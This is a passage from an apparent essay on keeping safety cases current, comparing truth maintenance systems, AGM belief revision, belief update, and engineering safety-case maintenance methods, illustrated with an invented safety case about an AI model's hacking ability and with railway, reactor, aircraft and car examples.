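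In a safety case, labels grow when claims have alternative lines of support. If a claim needs all of its sub-claims, and each has only one line of support, the claim's label contains a single environment, however many assumptions there are. If the claim needs ten sub-claims and each has two independent lines of support, the label contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, environments. With 20 such sub-claims, it contains more than a million. Cases written in GSN or CAE seldom include such alternatives, so most of their labels would be short. Label size would become a problem if a developer had several backup safeguards for every risk and recorded them all.

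Labels also make the record slow to change. Provan shows that updating the labels after one new justification can, in the worst case, take as much work as computing them from scratch. In 1987 Reiter and de Kleer had described a choice between compiling and interpreting the record. Compiling means working out the support for every statement in advance, which makes changes slow but questions quick to answer. Interpreting means storing the justifications as they arrive and working out the support only when someone asks, which suits a user who makes many changes and asks few questions.

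A developer who edits a safety case every week and wants to compare three or four planned updates is that kind of user. Relabelling an IN and OUT network once for each update would be enough. Complete labels are worth computing when a reviewer wants to know which combinations of failures would undermine a claim, and the developer could compute them just for that review.

### Keeping labels short

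Researchers also looked for ways to compute less. In *Focusing the ATMS*, Forbus and de Kleer (1988) have the problem-solving program name a focus environment, the set of assumptions that matter for its current task. Rules written for this purpose run only if their conditions follow from the focus. They give the example of a program helping to design a chip in CMOS technology when outside circumstances force a switch to gallium arsenide. The CMOS design is still consistent, so an ordinary ATMS program would keep developing it even though nobody wants it any more.

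For a safety case, the focus could be the assumptions that hold for the deployed model or for one planned update. This saves work on model versions that nobody intends to release, but the developer might miss a combination of assumptions outside the focus that matters after an unplanned change.

In *CATMS*, DeCoste and Collins (1991) shorten the labels. They trace the labels' growth to the step that merges every combination of environments. When a merge would produce more than about 50 combinations, their program turns one of the statements with a long label into an assumption. Other labels can then refer to that statement alone, and the program stores the environments that imply it in a separate structure.

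If the program did this to C1 and C2, T's label would be {{C1}, {C2}}. If the developer then asked whether T holds under {A1, A2}, the program would first add any assumptions that the set implies, giving {A1, A2, C1}, and then make the usual subset test. The answer would be the same as before, but each question would take more work.

DeCoste and Collins compared their program with de Kleer's on two problems in qualitative physics, a way of reasoning about physical systems without exact numbers. On a model of a mechanical linkage, the average label fell from 9.91 environments to 1.46, and the running time from 479.9 seconds to 244.4. On a simpler model of liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5, because the labels were already short.

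Shortened labels are harder for a person to use. The label {{C1}, {C2}} suggests two independent lines of support, even if both depend on A2. The program would still give the right answer about the fine-tuned model, but a reviewer who read only the label would miss the single point of failure. DeCoste and Collins acknowledge that some programs, including one that diagnoses circuits, need the full labels. They suggest either expanding the shortened labels for these programs or protecting certain labels from being shortened. A safety case would need that protection for its top claims.

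### Degrees of belief

All these programs treat support as all or nothing. A1, the assumption that the hacking test drew out the model's full ability, counts the same whether the testers tried for a day or for three months. Falkenhainer's *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (2013), an online reissue of a 1986 paper, describes a program that stores degrees of belief instead. The program builds on Doyle's design but drops the out-lists. For each statement, it keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the support in its favor and one for the support against it. If there is no evidence either way, both are 0. "Birds fly" might have 0.9 in favor and 0.05 against.

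The program follows the links in the network and recalculates these numbers whenever one of them changes. The rules come from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. In the simple case where nothing counts against a statement, they are:

- For a list of k statements that must all hold, add up their support and subtract k − 1. If the result is negative, use 0.
- For a link that is itself uncertain, multiply the support by the strength of the link.
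- For two separate sources with support a and b, the combined support is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose A1 has support of 0.9, A4 has 0.8, and everything else in the cyber case is certain. C1 then has support of 0.9, C2 has 0.8, and T has 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.98. If fine-tuning removes all the support for A2, C1 falls to 0 and T falls to 0.8. Doyle's system would have kept T at IN throughout and not shown that the case had weakened.

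When a belief changes, the program has to subtract its old contribution from everything that depends on it before adding the new one. It stops following a change once the effect is smaller than 0.001. It also rejects any record that contains a loop, because the evidence for a statement in a loop could be counted again as further support for that statement.

The program can still double count in a less obvious way, because the rule for separate sources works only if the sources are independent. Suppose A4 depends on A2, A2 has support of 0.9, and everything else is certain. C1 and C2 each have support of 0.9, and the program combines them into 0.99 for T. But both fail if A2 is false, so T can't be better supported than A2. Falkenhainer noticed a related problem. If a user records that A implies B and B implies C, and then adds the shortcut that A implies C, belief in C goes up although the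 user has learned nothing new.

An ATMS label would show the shared assumption, and researchers have also added degrees of certainty to the ATMS. In the possibilistic version that Wotawa describes, a chain of reasoning is only as certain as its weakest step, and a conclusion is as certain as its most certain chain. With A2 at 0.9, T gets 0.9, and the shared assumption is not counted twice. However, a second, independent line of support adds nothing, so T in the earlier example would have 0.9 instead of 0.98.

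Both methods need someone to supply the starting numbers. A developer can count how many exercises a model failed, but has no comparable measurement to support a figure of 0.9 for the assumption that the testers tried hard enough.

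## 1985 to 1992: rules for giving up as little as possible

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, but it gives little help in choosing which assumption to drop. While computer scientists were building these systems, a small group of philosophers and logicians worked on how to make that choice. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had studied how legal codes change, and Peter Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. Together they wrote *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which presents the theory known as AGM, after their initials.

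Shapiro picks out two ideas behind the theory. A change of belief should lose as little information as possible, and if some beliefs matter more than others, the least important should be dropped first. Shapiro surveyed both fields and was amazed that they almost never cited each other.

### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM theory represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. If K contains C1, it also contains "C1 or it is raining in Paris" and endless others like it. Nobody holds all of these in mind, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) adopts the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, in which K contains whatever a person is committed to believing.

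There are three operations on a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates contraction with a faulty measuring instrument. The reasons for some beliefs turn out to be invalid, so those beliefs have to be given up without replacement. A developer who finds a bug in a grading script is in the same position. A successful attack that contradicts C1 calls for revision instead.

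Revision combines the other two operations. It first removes any belief in ¬p ("not p"), then adds p. The Levi identity writes this as K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Expansion has only one sensible definition, but there are usually several ways to contract a belief set. AGM theory therefore lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational method must meet. In the table, Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X.

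| Postulate | For contraction | For revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is a belief set: K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is a belief set: K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) |
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth: p ∉ K ÷ p | p is included: p ∈ K ∗ p |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing comes in that expansion would not add: K ∗ p ⊆ K + p |
| Vacuity | If p was not in K, nothing changes: K ÷ p = K | If ¬p was not in K, p is simply added: K ∗ p = K + p |
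| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect |
| Recovery | Putting p back restores every old belief: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | No counterpart |
| Consistency | No counterpart | The result is consistent if p is |

Two supplementary postulates for revision govern compound information. Hans Rott showed that, given the other postulates, these two are equivalent to requiring that K ∗ (p or q) equal K ∗ p, K ∗ q, or the set of beliefs those two results share. Suppose a developer learns only that either a test or a weights record is at fault. The developer's revised beliefs must then be the ones it would hold after learning that the test was at fault, the ones it would hold after learning that the record was, or the beliefs common to both cases.

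The postulates for revision still permit some drastic changes. They allow a method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that discards all of K whenever new information contradicts it and keeps only the new information and its consequences. Under this method, one hacking test result that contradicted K would also erase every claim about biological weapons. Later logicians added postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

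### Choosing what to blame

Suppose a new test shows that the deployed model can give serious help with a cyberattack, which contradicts C1. In the invented case, C1 followed from the low score E1 and the assumptions A1 (the old test drew out the model's full ability) and A2 (the deployed weights are the tested weights). Nobody disputes the score, so we treat it as fixed and write the rest of the inference as a rule, R: if A1 and A2 are true, then C1 is true.

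The developer follows the Levi identity, first contracting by C1 and then adding ¬C1. Contraction begins with a list of remainders, which are sets of premises that don't imply C1 but would if any one missing premise were put back. C1 needs all three premises, so there are three remainders, each with one premise missing.

| Premise given up | Remainder | What follows after adding ¬C1 |
|---|---|---|
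| A1 | {A2, R} | The old test missed some of the model's ability. |
| A2 | {A1, R} | The deployed weights are not the tested weights. |
| R | {A1, A2} | A low score in a thorough test of these weights doesn't establish C1, perhaps because the exercises differ from real attacks. |

The developer can then use partial meet contraction, the main invention of the 1985 paper, which means selecting the best remainders and keeping only what they have in common. Selecting one remainder gives up a single premise, but selecting all three leaves nothing, because no premise appears in every remainder. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a method of contracting a belief set satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

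Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, to decide which remainders are best. Suppose A2 ranks highest because software compared the fingerprints of the two sets of weights. R comes next, and A1 ranks lowest because the testers had only a week. The best remainder is then {A2, R}, and the developer blames the old test. If nobody had compared the fingerprints, A2 might rank lowest, and the developer would blame the weights record. If A1 and R tied for lowest, the best remainders would be {A2, R} and {A1, A2}. They share only A2, so the developer would give up both A1 and R.

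In the full theory, the ranking covers every sentence. A sentence ranks at least as high as anything that implies it, and "p and q" ranks as high as the lower of its two parts. A belief q survives contraction by p if "p or q" ranks above p. In the first ranking, C1 ranks no higher than A1, because every proof of C1 needs A1. "C1 or A2" follows from A2 alone, so it ranks as high as A2, and A2 survives contraction by C1. "C1 or A1" has no proof without A1, so it ranks the same as C1, and A1 does not survive.

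If the ranking is wrong, the answer may be wrong too. Gärdenfors wanted beliefs with more explanatory power to rank higher, so that people would give up a single factual statement before a law of nature. By that standard R should rank high, because the developer uses it for every version of the model. But R's usefulness is not evidence that it is true, and an error in R would affect more claims than an error in one test.

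Doyle (1992) mentions other possible grounds, such as how specific a belief is, how recent it is, how probable it is and how much authority its source has. These can conflict, and Doyle relates the problem of combining them to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method can combine people's rankings and meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Ranking broad categories is easier than ranking hundreds of statements, and Shapiro mentions that the researcher Karen Ehrlich did this in a working program. A developer could, for example, rank automatic checks above expert judgments. Investigators can use such a ranking to decide where to look first, but it doesn't settle what went wrong.

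The new test could also be wrong. The success postulate requires that new information always be accepted, which makes it the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. Semi-revision, a later alternative, accepts new information only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In a safety case, wrongly accepting a test that shows danger removes a claim until someone repeats the test, but wrongly accepting one that shows safety could leave a dangerous model in service. It therefore makes sense for the developer to accept evidence of danger at once and to check evidence of safety before accepting it.

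### Recovery and the return to old weights

Recovery is the most disputed AGM postulate, though it fits simple cases well. Someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to their original beliefs.

Recovery holds for belief sets because they contain all their logical consequences. If q is in K, then "if p then q" is also in K. That conditional never helps to prove p, so contraction by p always keeps it. When p is added back, q follows from p and the conditional.

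The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised the standard counterexamples to recovery. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing she had a child. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader should again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only source for either. In another, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and therefore also the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. By recovery, they must again conclude that he is a mass murderer.

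Safety records have the same problem. Suppose a developer believes that the deployed model passed a hacking test, then finds that the test records may belong to a different model. The developer stops believing that the deployed model has passed any safety test. A week later the model passes a privacy test, which is a safety test, so under recovery the developer would again believe that it passed the hacking test.

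Going back to old weights looks like a much better case for recovery. The developer gives up A2 when it deploys the fine-tuned model and restores A2 when it redeploys the old weights, and C1 should come back with it.

But suppose the developer discovers in the meantime that the old test was too easy, and gives up A1. The belief set still contains "if A2 then C1", which survived the removal of A2. This conditional doesn't imply A1, so the postulates allow it to survive the removal of A1 too, even though A1 was part of the reason for it. When the old weights return, A2 and the conditional together restore C1, even though the developer has rejected the test it rests on. An entrenchment ranking would prevent this only if someone ranked the conditional correctly.

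Logicians have tried to define contraction on belief sets without recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal is perhaps the most plausible attempt, but it ties unrelated beliefs together. Given any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other, even if one is about where the car is and the other is that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery for belief sets as an open problem.

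### Belief bases

The difficulty disappears if the record separates the beliefs someone holds in their own right from those that only follow from them. A belief base lists the first kind. A belief of the second kind is kept only while the list still implies it.

Fine-tuning reduces the base {A1, A2, R} to {A1, R}, so C1 no longer follows. If the developer then restores the old weights, A2 returns and C1 follows again. If the developer has rejected A1 in the meantime, restoring the weights gives only {A2, R}, and C1 still doesn't follow. Both results are correct because the base never contained "if A2 then C1" as a separate belief.

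Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases. In one example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's base contains the first belief and the statement that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her to vote against it. The two versions of A4 in the invented case differed in a similar way, although all the claims were the same until the developer fine-tuned the model.

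Belief bases also handle contradictions better than belief sets. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, and it contains every sentence in the language. If two laboratories reported opposite results, a belief set containing both would also contain "the filter works" and "the filter doesn't work". A base can contain both reports without containing every other sentence, and the developer can restore consistency later by removing one.

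In kernel contraction, a method for bases, the developer removes p by giving up at least one sentence from each kernel of p. A kernel of p is a minimal set of base sentences that implies p. The environments in de Kleer's ATMS labels are much like kernels with the rules left out.

### When the world changes

All three AGM operations describe someone learning about a world that stays the same, but a fine-tune changes the model itself. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates could cover both kinds of case. They kept "revision" for new information about a static world and used "update" for adjusting beliefs to match a world that has changed. Since developers also speak of updating models, "belief update" is a clearer name for the second operation.

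*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through their best-known example. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. They then tell a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. Afterwards, the book is not on the table. This is consistent with the earlier belief, so under vacuity, revision adds it and concludes that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table, the table is now empty, because the robot didn't move the magazine.

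Belief update takes each possible situation separately, changes it as little as the new information requires, and keeps all the results. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty. If the magazine was there, it still is. So the observer should conclude only that the book is not on the table.

The same mistake is easy to make in a safety case. Suppose a developer tests the model and its filter together, and no serious help gets through. The developer concludes that either the model lacks the ability (C1) or the filter blocks such help (C2), or both. Then C2 turns out to be false. What the developer can then conclude about C1 depends on whether the filter never worked or the developer has just replaced it with one that doesn't.

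| Situation before | The filter never worked (revision) | The new filter doesn't work (belief update) |
|---|---|---|
| C1 true, C2 true | Ruled out | C1 true, C2 false |
| C1 true, C2 false | Still possible | C1 true, C2 false |
| C1 false, C2 true | Ruled out | C1 false, C2 false |
| Conclusion about C1 | True | Unknown |

If the filter never worked, C1 is the only remaining explanation for the clean test. If the filter is new, the old result doesn't support C1. A developer who confused the two cases would treat the loss of a safeguard as proof that the model is harmless.

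Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for belief update keep closure, success and extensionality. They differ from the AGM postulates in three main ways:

- Vacuity goes. New information leaves K unchanged if K already contains it, but information that is merely consistent with K may still remove old beliefs.
- An inconsistent K stays inconsistent. Revision by a consistent sentence always repairs a contradiction, but belief update never does. Releasing a new model doesn't resolve a conflict between two tests of the old one.
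- The result for K consists of the beliefs that hold in the results for every situation K allows.

The remaining postulates mostly govern how the results for related pieces of information fit together.

Belief update has its own weakness when applied to fine-tuning, caused by the principle of minimal change. Suppose the developer is certain of A1, A2 and C1, and fine-tuning makes A2 false. On the most natural measure, the closest situation to the old one differs only in A2, so the developer keeps C1. The developer would then be assuming, without argument, that the new weights are as poor at hacking as the old ones.

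The postulates allow other measures of closeness, but Aravanis shows that some of them still lead to the conclusion that the magazine is on the table. Aravanis rules these out by requiring that a change preserve anything irrelevant to the new information. Relevance depends on shared vocabulary, and a statement that the weights have changed doesn't mention hacking, so this requirement would preserve C1 too. Aravanis also sketches a version that takes causes into account, which would require a developer to record that weights affect ability. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) concludes more generally that Katsuno and Mendelzon's belief update rests on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

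A safer approach, also from Katsuno and Mendelzon, is to attach a time to every sentence. In a safety case, a model version can serve as the time. E1 becomes "the March weights scored below the threshold", and C1 becomes a separate claim for each version. Releasing new weights in April changes nothing about the March model. The April model's C1 has no support until someone tests that model or gives a carry-over argument, which is a reason to think the March result still holds for it.

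Finding a flaw in an old test is different because the world hasn't changed and the developer was wrong about it all along. This is a case of revision, or strictly of contraction if the flaw only removes a reason to believe a claim. Suppose the April case relies on the March test through a carry-over argument, while the May case cites a new test. If the developer finds in June that the March grader marked successful attacks as failures, the March and April claims lose that support. The May claim keeps its support unless the new test used the same grader. A fine-tune therefore casts doubt on claims about the new version and any later ones built on it, while a flawed test affects every version whose case relies on it, including old versions that customers may still be running.

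### Keeping a belief after its reasons have gone

Suppose a company's rules let a hacking test count for one year. The year ends without a repeat test or an incident. C1 has lost its only evidence, but nothing contradicts the claim.

A foundations theory requires a satisfactory reason for each belief, so C1 must be dropped. A coherence theory lets a belief stay as long as it fits with the others, so C1 stays. Doyle's truth maintenance system became the usual example of a foundations theory, and AGM theory became the usual example of a coherence theory.

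The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in the 1986 book *Change in View*, holding that a person may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to". According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman argues that people mostly can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds. A foundations theory would therefore require them to abandon most of what they believe. Harman would have them drop a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

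By that test, C1 survives the end of the year, since an old result isn't necessarily a bad one. It is less clear whether C1 survives a fine-tune. The developer knows that A2 is false, and could reasonably count that as a positive belief that the old reason is no good.

Some philosophers go further and hold that believing a claim is itself some justification for it, a thesis described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. In a safety case, this would let a developer count its own confidence in a claim as evidence for it.

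In a passage that Doyle quotes, Gärdenfors objected to foundations theories because it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". The effort seemed wasted to him because it is "not very often that a justification for a belief is actually withdrawn". That may be true of everyday beliefs, but a developer who changes a model every few weeks withdraws justifications often.

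Gärdenfors also thought that an entrenchment ranking could largely replace recorded reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears a hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing a hat. If they stop believing that it is raining, whether they still believe Oscar is wearing a hat depends on how they rank "rain or hat" against "rain or no hat". If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, "rain or no hat" ranks higher and they drop the belief about the hat. A ranking could make C1 depend on the test in the same way. But to choose that ranking, the developer would already have to know that the test was the only reason for C1, which is the information a dependency record stores.

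Doyle answered both points in 1992. If every reason has an empty out-list, the time needed to update the beliefs grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. The known way of storing an entrenchment ranking can take space that grows exponentially with the size of the belief base. If rankings did contain all the information in the reasons, keeping them current would take about as much work as keeping the reasons current.

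Doyle also doubted that anyone could reconstruct reasons from rankings. On the best available definition, p is a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q. This definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. In the first version of the invented case, T survives the loss of C1 alone or C2 alone, so neither would count as a reason for T.

As for human memory, Doyle pointed out that a useful program doesn't have to reason the way people do. His system can even imitate Harman's rule if the user sets up each belief like the Wednesday meeting, with "this belief has been directly challenged" as the only node on its out-list.

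This device lets a developer choose a policy for each claim. A minor claim about the tone of a model's answers could stand until someone complains. If C1 had the same kind of justification, it would stay IN after every fine-tune, but a reviewer could see that it rested on no one having challenged it rather than on a test.

Feldman suggests a middle position between the two theories. People often lose their original reason for a belief and acquire another. For example, Feldman no longer remembered how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny for a picnic is unjustified if there is no forecast or similar track record to support it, even if nothing contradicts it.

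For C1, Feldman's distinction separates a carry-over argument from mere habit. If a developer has measured many similar fine-tunes and found that they hardly changed hacking ability, that record is a current reason for C1, and the developer can enter it as a new justification with its own assumptions. A developer without such measurements is in the same position as the person planning the picnic.

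Later philosophers also questioned whether AGM theory represents coherence properly. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses usually associated with coherentism conflict with the use of logically closed belief sets, because closure mixes derived beliefs with the rest. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that any account of belief revision needs the arguments behind the beliefs, including arguments that new information can defeat, as well as the beliefs themselves and their logical relations.

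The burden of proof in safety cases favors the foundations side, so an expired test leaves C1 undermined even if everyone at the company still believes it. The developer loses very little by recording this, because the old result stays on file and a new test or a good carry-over argument can restore the claim.

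## 1999 to 2021: tracing a change through an engineering safety argument

Safety engineers had to keep long arguments up to date by hand. British railway regulations of 1994 required operators to revise their safety cases whenever appropriate, and the Ministry of Defence had a similar rule for software, but such standards included little guidance on how to do this. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999) set out a procedure that uses the links in a GSN diagram.

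They drew on published work and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, and found four problems. One was that engineers could fail to see that a change mattered. On some British trains, for example, a buzzer sounds when the train passes a signal at danger, and the safety argument assumes that the driver will react. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by instinct. That assumption is then false, even though nobody has modified the train.

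Even when engineers recognized a change, they had trouble tracing its knock-on effects, because the dependencies between parts of the argument were hard to see in pages of text. Many assumptions weren't written down, so finding out what a change affected took "detective work". Engineers also had to decide how much of the safety case to rewrite, from none of it to all of it. If they didn't record why, reviewers had little reason to trust the result.

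### Damage and recovery

Steps 1 to 3 of the procedure make up the damage phase, and steps 4 and 5 the recovery phase.

1. Recognize that something has challenged the safety case, such as a new regulation, a design change, or operating data that contradict a prediction.
2. Find the elements of the goal structure that the challenge hits directly, and draw a cross over them.
3. Follow the links from those elements to see what else the challenge may affect.
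4. Choose a repair. The engineer can weaken a claim, restrict the conditions under which it applies, find new evidence, or change the system.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, until the claims rest on the available evidence again.

Step 3 has two rules for how a challenge spreads. A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution spreads to the elements it supports, the elements that support it, and its context. A challenge to an assumption or other context spreads to every element the author attached it to and everything below those elements. If nobody intervened, a challenge could spread up to the top claim and back down every other branch.

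The engineer has to look at each element the challenge reaches and decide whether it needs more investigation or can stand. Kelly and McDermid don't think software can make that decision. Their tool, the Safety Argument Manager, lists every possible effect, and the engineer chooses which paths to follow. When an engineer decides that a change doesn't affect an element, Kelly and McDermid recommend writing the reason on the diagram, because a wrong decision can cause the engineer to miss the rest of the damage.

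The worked example is a trip system that must respond within five seconds to shut down a nuclear reactor. An analysis of the code puts the worst-case time at 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They put a cross over the analysis results and follow the links up to the 2.7-second claim, then to the five-second claim. They can stop there because the tests still support the five-second claim. But they have to work out that either result would be enough, since finished GSN diagrams don't normally mark alternatives.

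The engineers could leave the damage unrepaired, but the argument would be weaker because the tests may never have triggered the slowest path through the code. Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would change the 2.7-second claim to 2.9 and leave the five-second claim alone. Kelly and McDermid recommend building such margins into an argument as a "crumple zone" that absorbs later changes.

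A design change that restores one claim may invalidate evidence for another, so engineers have to take it through the damage phase like any other change.

### False alarms and missed invalidations

Following the links produces a list of elements that a change may affect. The change usually invalidates fewer elements than that, by making them false, out of date or unfit for their role in the argument. Any method of tracking changes can flag an element that is still valid (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that the change has invalidated (a missed invalidation).

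Kelly and McDermid call their approach pessimistic because they accept false alarms in order to avoid missing anything. The approach can still miss an invalidation if an engineer stops too early or if the goal structure lacks a link. For example, engineers may calculate the probability of a hazard from a study of how components fail. The goal structure links each document to the claims it supports, but it may not link the documents to each other. An engineer who revises the study then has to know that the calculation is out of date.

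A missed invalidation is usually worse than a false alarm, because it leaves an unsupported claim in force, while a false alarm only wastes time. But repeated false alarms can lead to a missed invalidation, because engineers who have found the last fifty flags harmless may clear the next one without looking. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) describes similar habits at a company that makes industrial control systems, where developers had to answer a dozen questions about the effects of each change. One engineer saw newcomers "just filling in things" to move an issue along, and another could not tell whether his own answers were true.

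### Recording what each result came from

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, a short paper by Jaradat, Graydon and Iain Bate, deals with the missing links between documents. It gives each piece of evidence a version number and an input manifest, which lists the version of everything used to produce that evidence. If a manifest lists version 1.0 of something that has since reached version 1.1, a program can flag the evidence as out of date.

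The example is a system that monitors the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, where running out is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. Engineers have used a model checker, which examines every state a design can reach, to show that version 1.0 of the software architecture is free from livelock, a fault in which software keeps running but makes no progress. An engineer then moves the tasks of one software thread into another, calls the result version 1.1, and updates only the part of the argument about what those threads do. The program flags the livelock check because its manifest still lists version 1.0.

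If the inputs have manifests too, the program can follow the chain. After a new endurance test of a component, it would flag both the study of component failures and the hazard calculation that relied on that study. Software developers already used this idea in make, a program that rebuilds only the files whose inputs have changed.

In the invented cyber case, the manifest for the hacking test E1 would list the weights, the exercises, the prompts and the grading script. If the developer later found a fault in the grading script, they could search the manifests to find every result produced with it, on every version of the model.

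A version number shows that an input has changed, but not whether the change matters, so correcting a spelling mistake in the architecture document would flag the livelock check just as redesigning the software would. A change to an input that nobody had listed would not flag the check, even if it mattered. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built the checks, so they had no figures for how often either error would occur.

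### Setting limits in advance

In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat look for changes too small to matter. They start from a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures could combine to cause a hazard, with a probability for each failure. They use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far each probability can rise before the system misses its safety target. They then record that limit in a safety contract, as a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on.

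They apply this to the wheel brakes of an imaginary aircraft. The probability that faults in the control unit cause a loss of braking commands must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the current estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Failure | Current probability | Highest acceptable probability | Acceptable increase, as a multiple of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The validity monitor wrongly reports a failure | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 |
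| One power supply fails | 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 2,145 |

The monitor has less safety margin because its failure alone is enough to stop the braking commands. The control unit has two channels with separate power supplies, so losing one supply causes harm only if something else also fails.

Each of these limits assumes that no other probability rises at the same time. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases* (Jaradat and Bate, 2017) drops that assumption, using an extended method that shares the margin among several failures. Its example replaces the power supplies in both channels with less reliable models. If each new supply has a failure probability of 0.0003, the contracts for the two individual channels still hold. At 0.005 those contracts break, but a contract for the pair of channels holds. At 0.006 the control unit misses its target, although a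 single supply could have gone as high as 0.145 if no other probability had risen. Even at 0.0003, an engineer has to correct the description of the power supply in the safety argument.

A mistake in a contract can also hide a broken claim. Jaradat and colleagues' contract for the validity monitor allows the monitor's failure probability to increase by 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, but that figure is the highest acceptable value of the probability itself. The acceptable increase is only 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. If the probability increased by the full 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, the control unit's failure probability would reach about 3.38 × 10⁻⁵, above its target, while the contract still appeared to hold.

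Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, expect the technique to be less useful for software, because engineers find it hard to estimate how likely software is to fail. A developer could still write a contract for a test score. Suppose C1 requires the model to solve fewer than 25 of 100 hacking exercises, and it solves 10. If a fine-tuned version solves 14, C1 holds, as long as the test still draws out the model's full ability. The developer has to run the test either way, but writing a contract means deciding how to interpret the result before anyone knows the score or is under pressure to meet a release date.

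### Cutting down the false alarms

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) tried to make the tracing more precise in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*. One reason they give is an estimate that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year assessing the impact of changes. The estimate comes from Borg and colleagues' interviews with 14 people at the control-systems company, so it is weak evidence about the car industry. It amounts to one analysis a week at one to two hours each, though interviewees' answers for how long an average analysis takes ranged from five minutes to two days.

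Their algorithm marks an element "revise" if its wording may have to change, "recheck" if only its truth or validity is in doubt, and "reuse" otherwise. This distinction limits how far a change spreads. A reworded element affects its immediate neighbors in every direction, but doubt about an element's truth spreads only upwards, to the conclusions that rely on it.

The worked example for the algorithm is a car's power sliding door, which must not move when the car is going faster than 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a switch cuts the power to the door as a second safeguard. When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight elements for revision and four for rechecking.

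Kokaly and colleagues describe six ways to improve precision and calculate how much work one of them would save. It links individual terms in a claim, rather than the whole claim, to parts of the design, so an engineer has to revise only the words about the missing switch. If revising an item takes two units of work and rechecking it takes one, the total falls from 48 units to 28, though they chose those values themselves. The algorithm still flags 12 elements, so the change reduces rewriting but not false alarms.

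A different technique would remove flags by ignoring kinds of change that can't affect a claim. Suppose the designers add "stuck" to the door's possible states, which used to be "open" and "closed". A claim that the driver gets a warning if the door is open at speed can stay as it is. If the claim is worded with "not closed" instead of "open", someone has to review it, because a stuck door is not closed. An expert has to record in advance which changes matter to which links, and a wrong entry could leave an invalidated claim unflagged.

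### What tools could do by 2021

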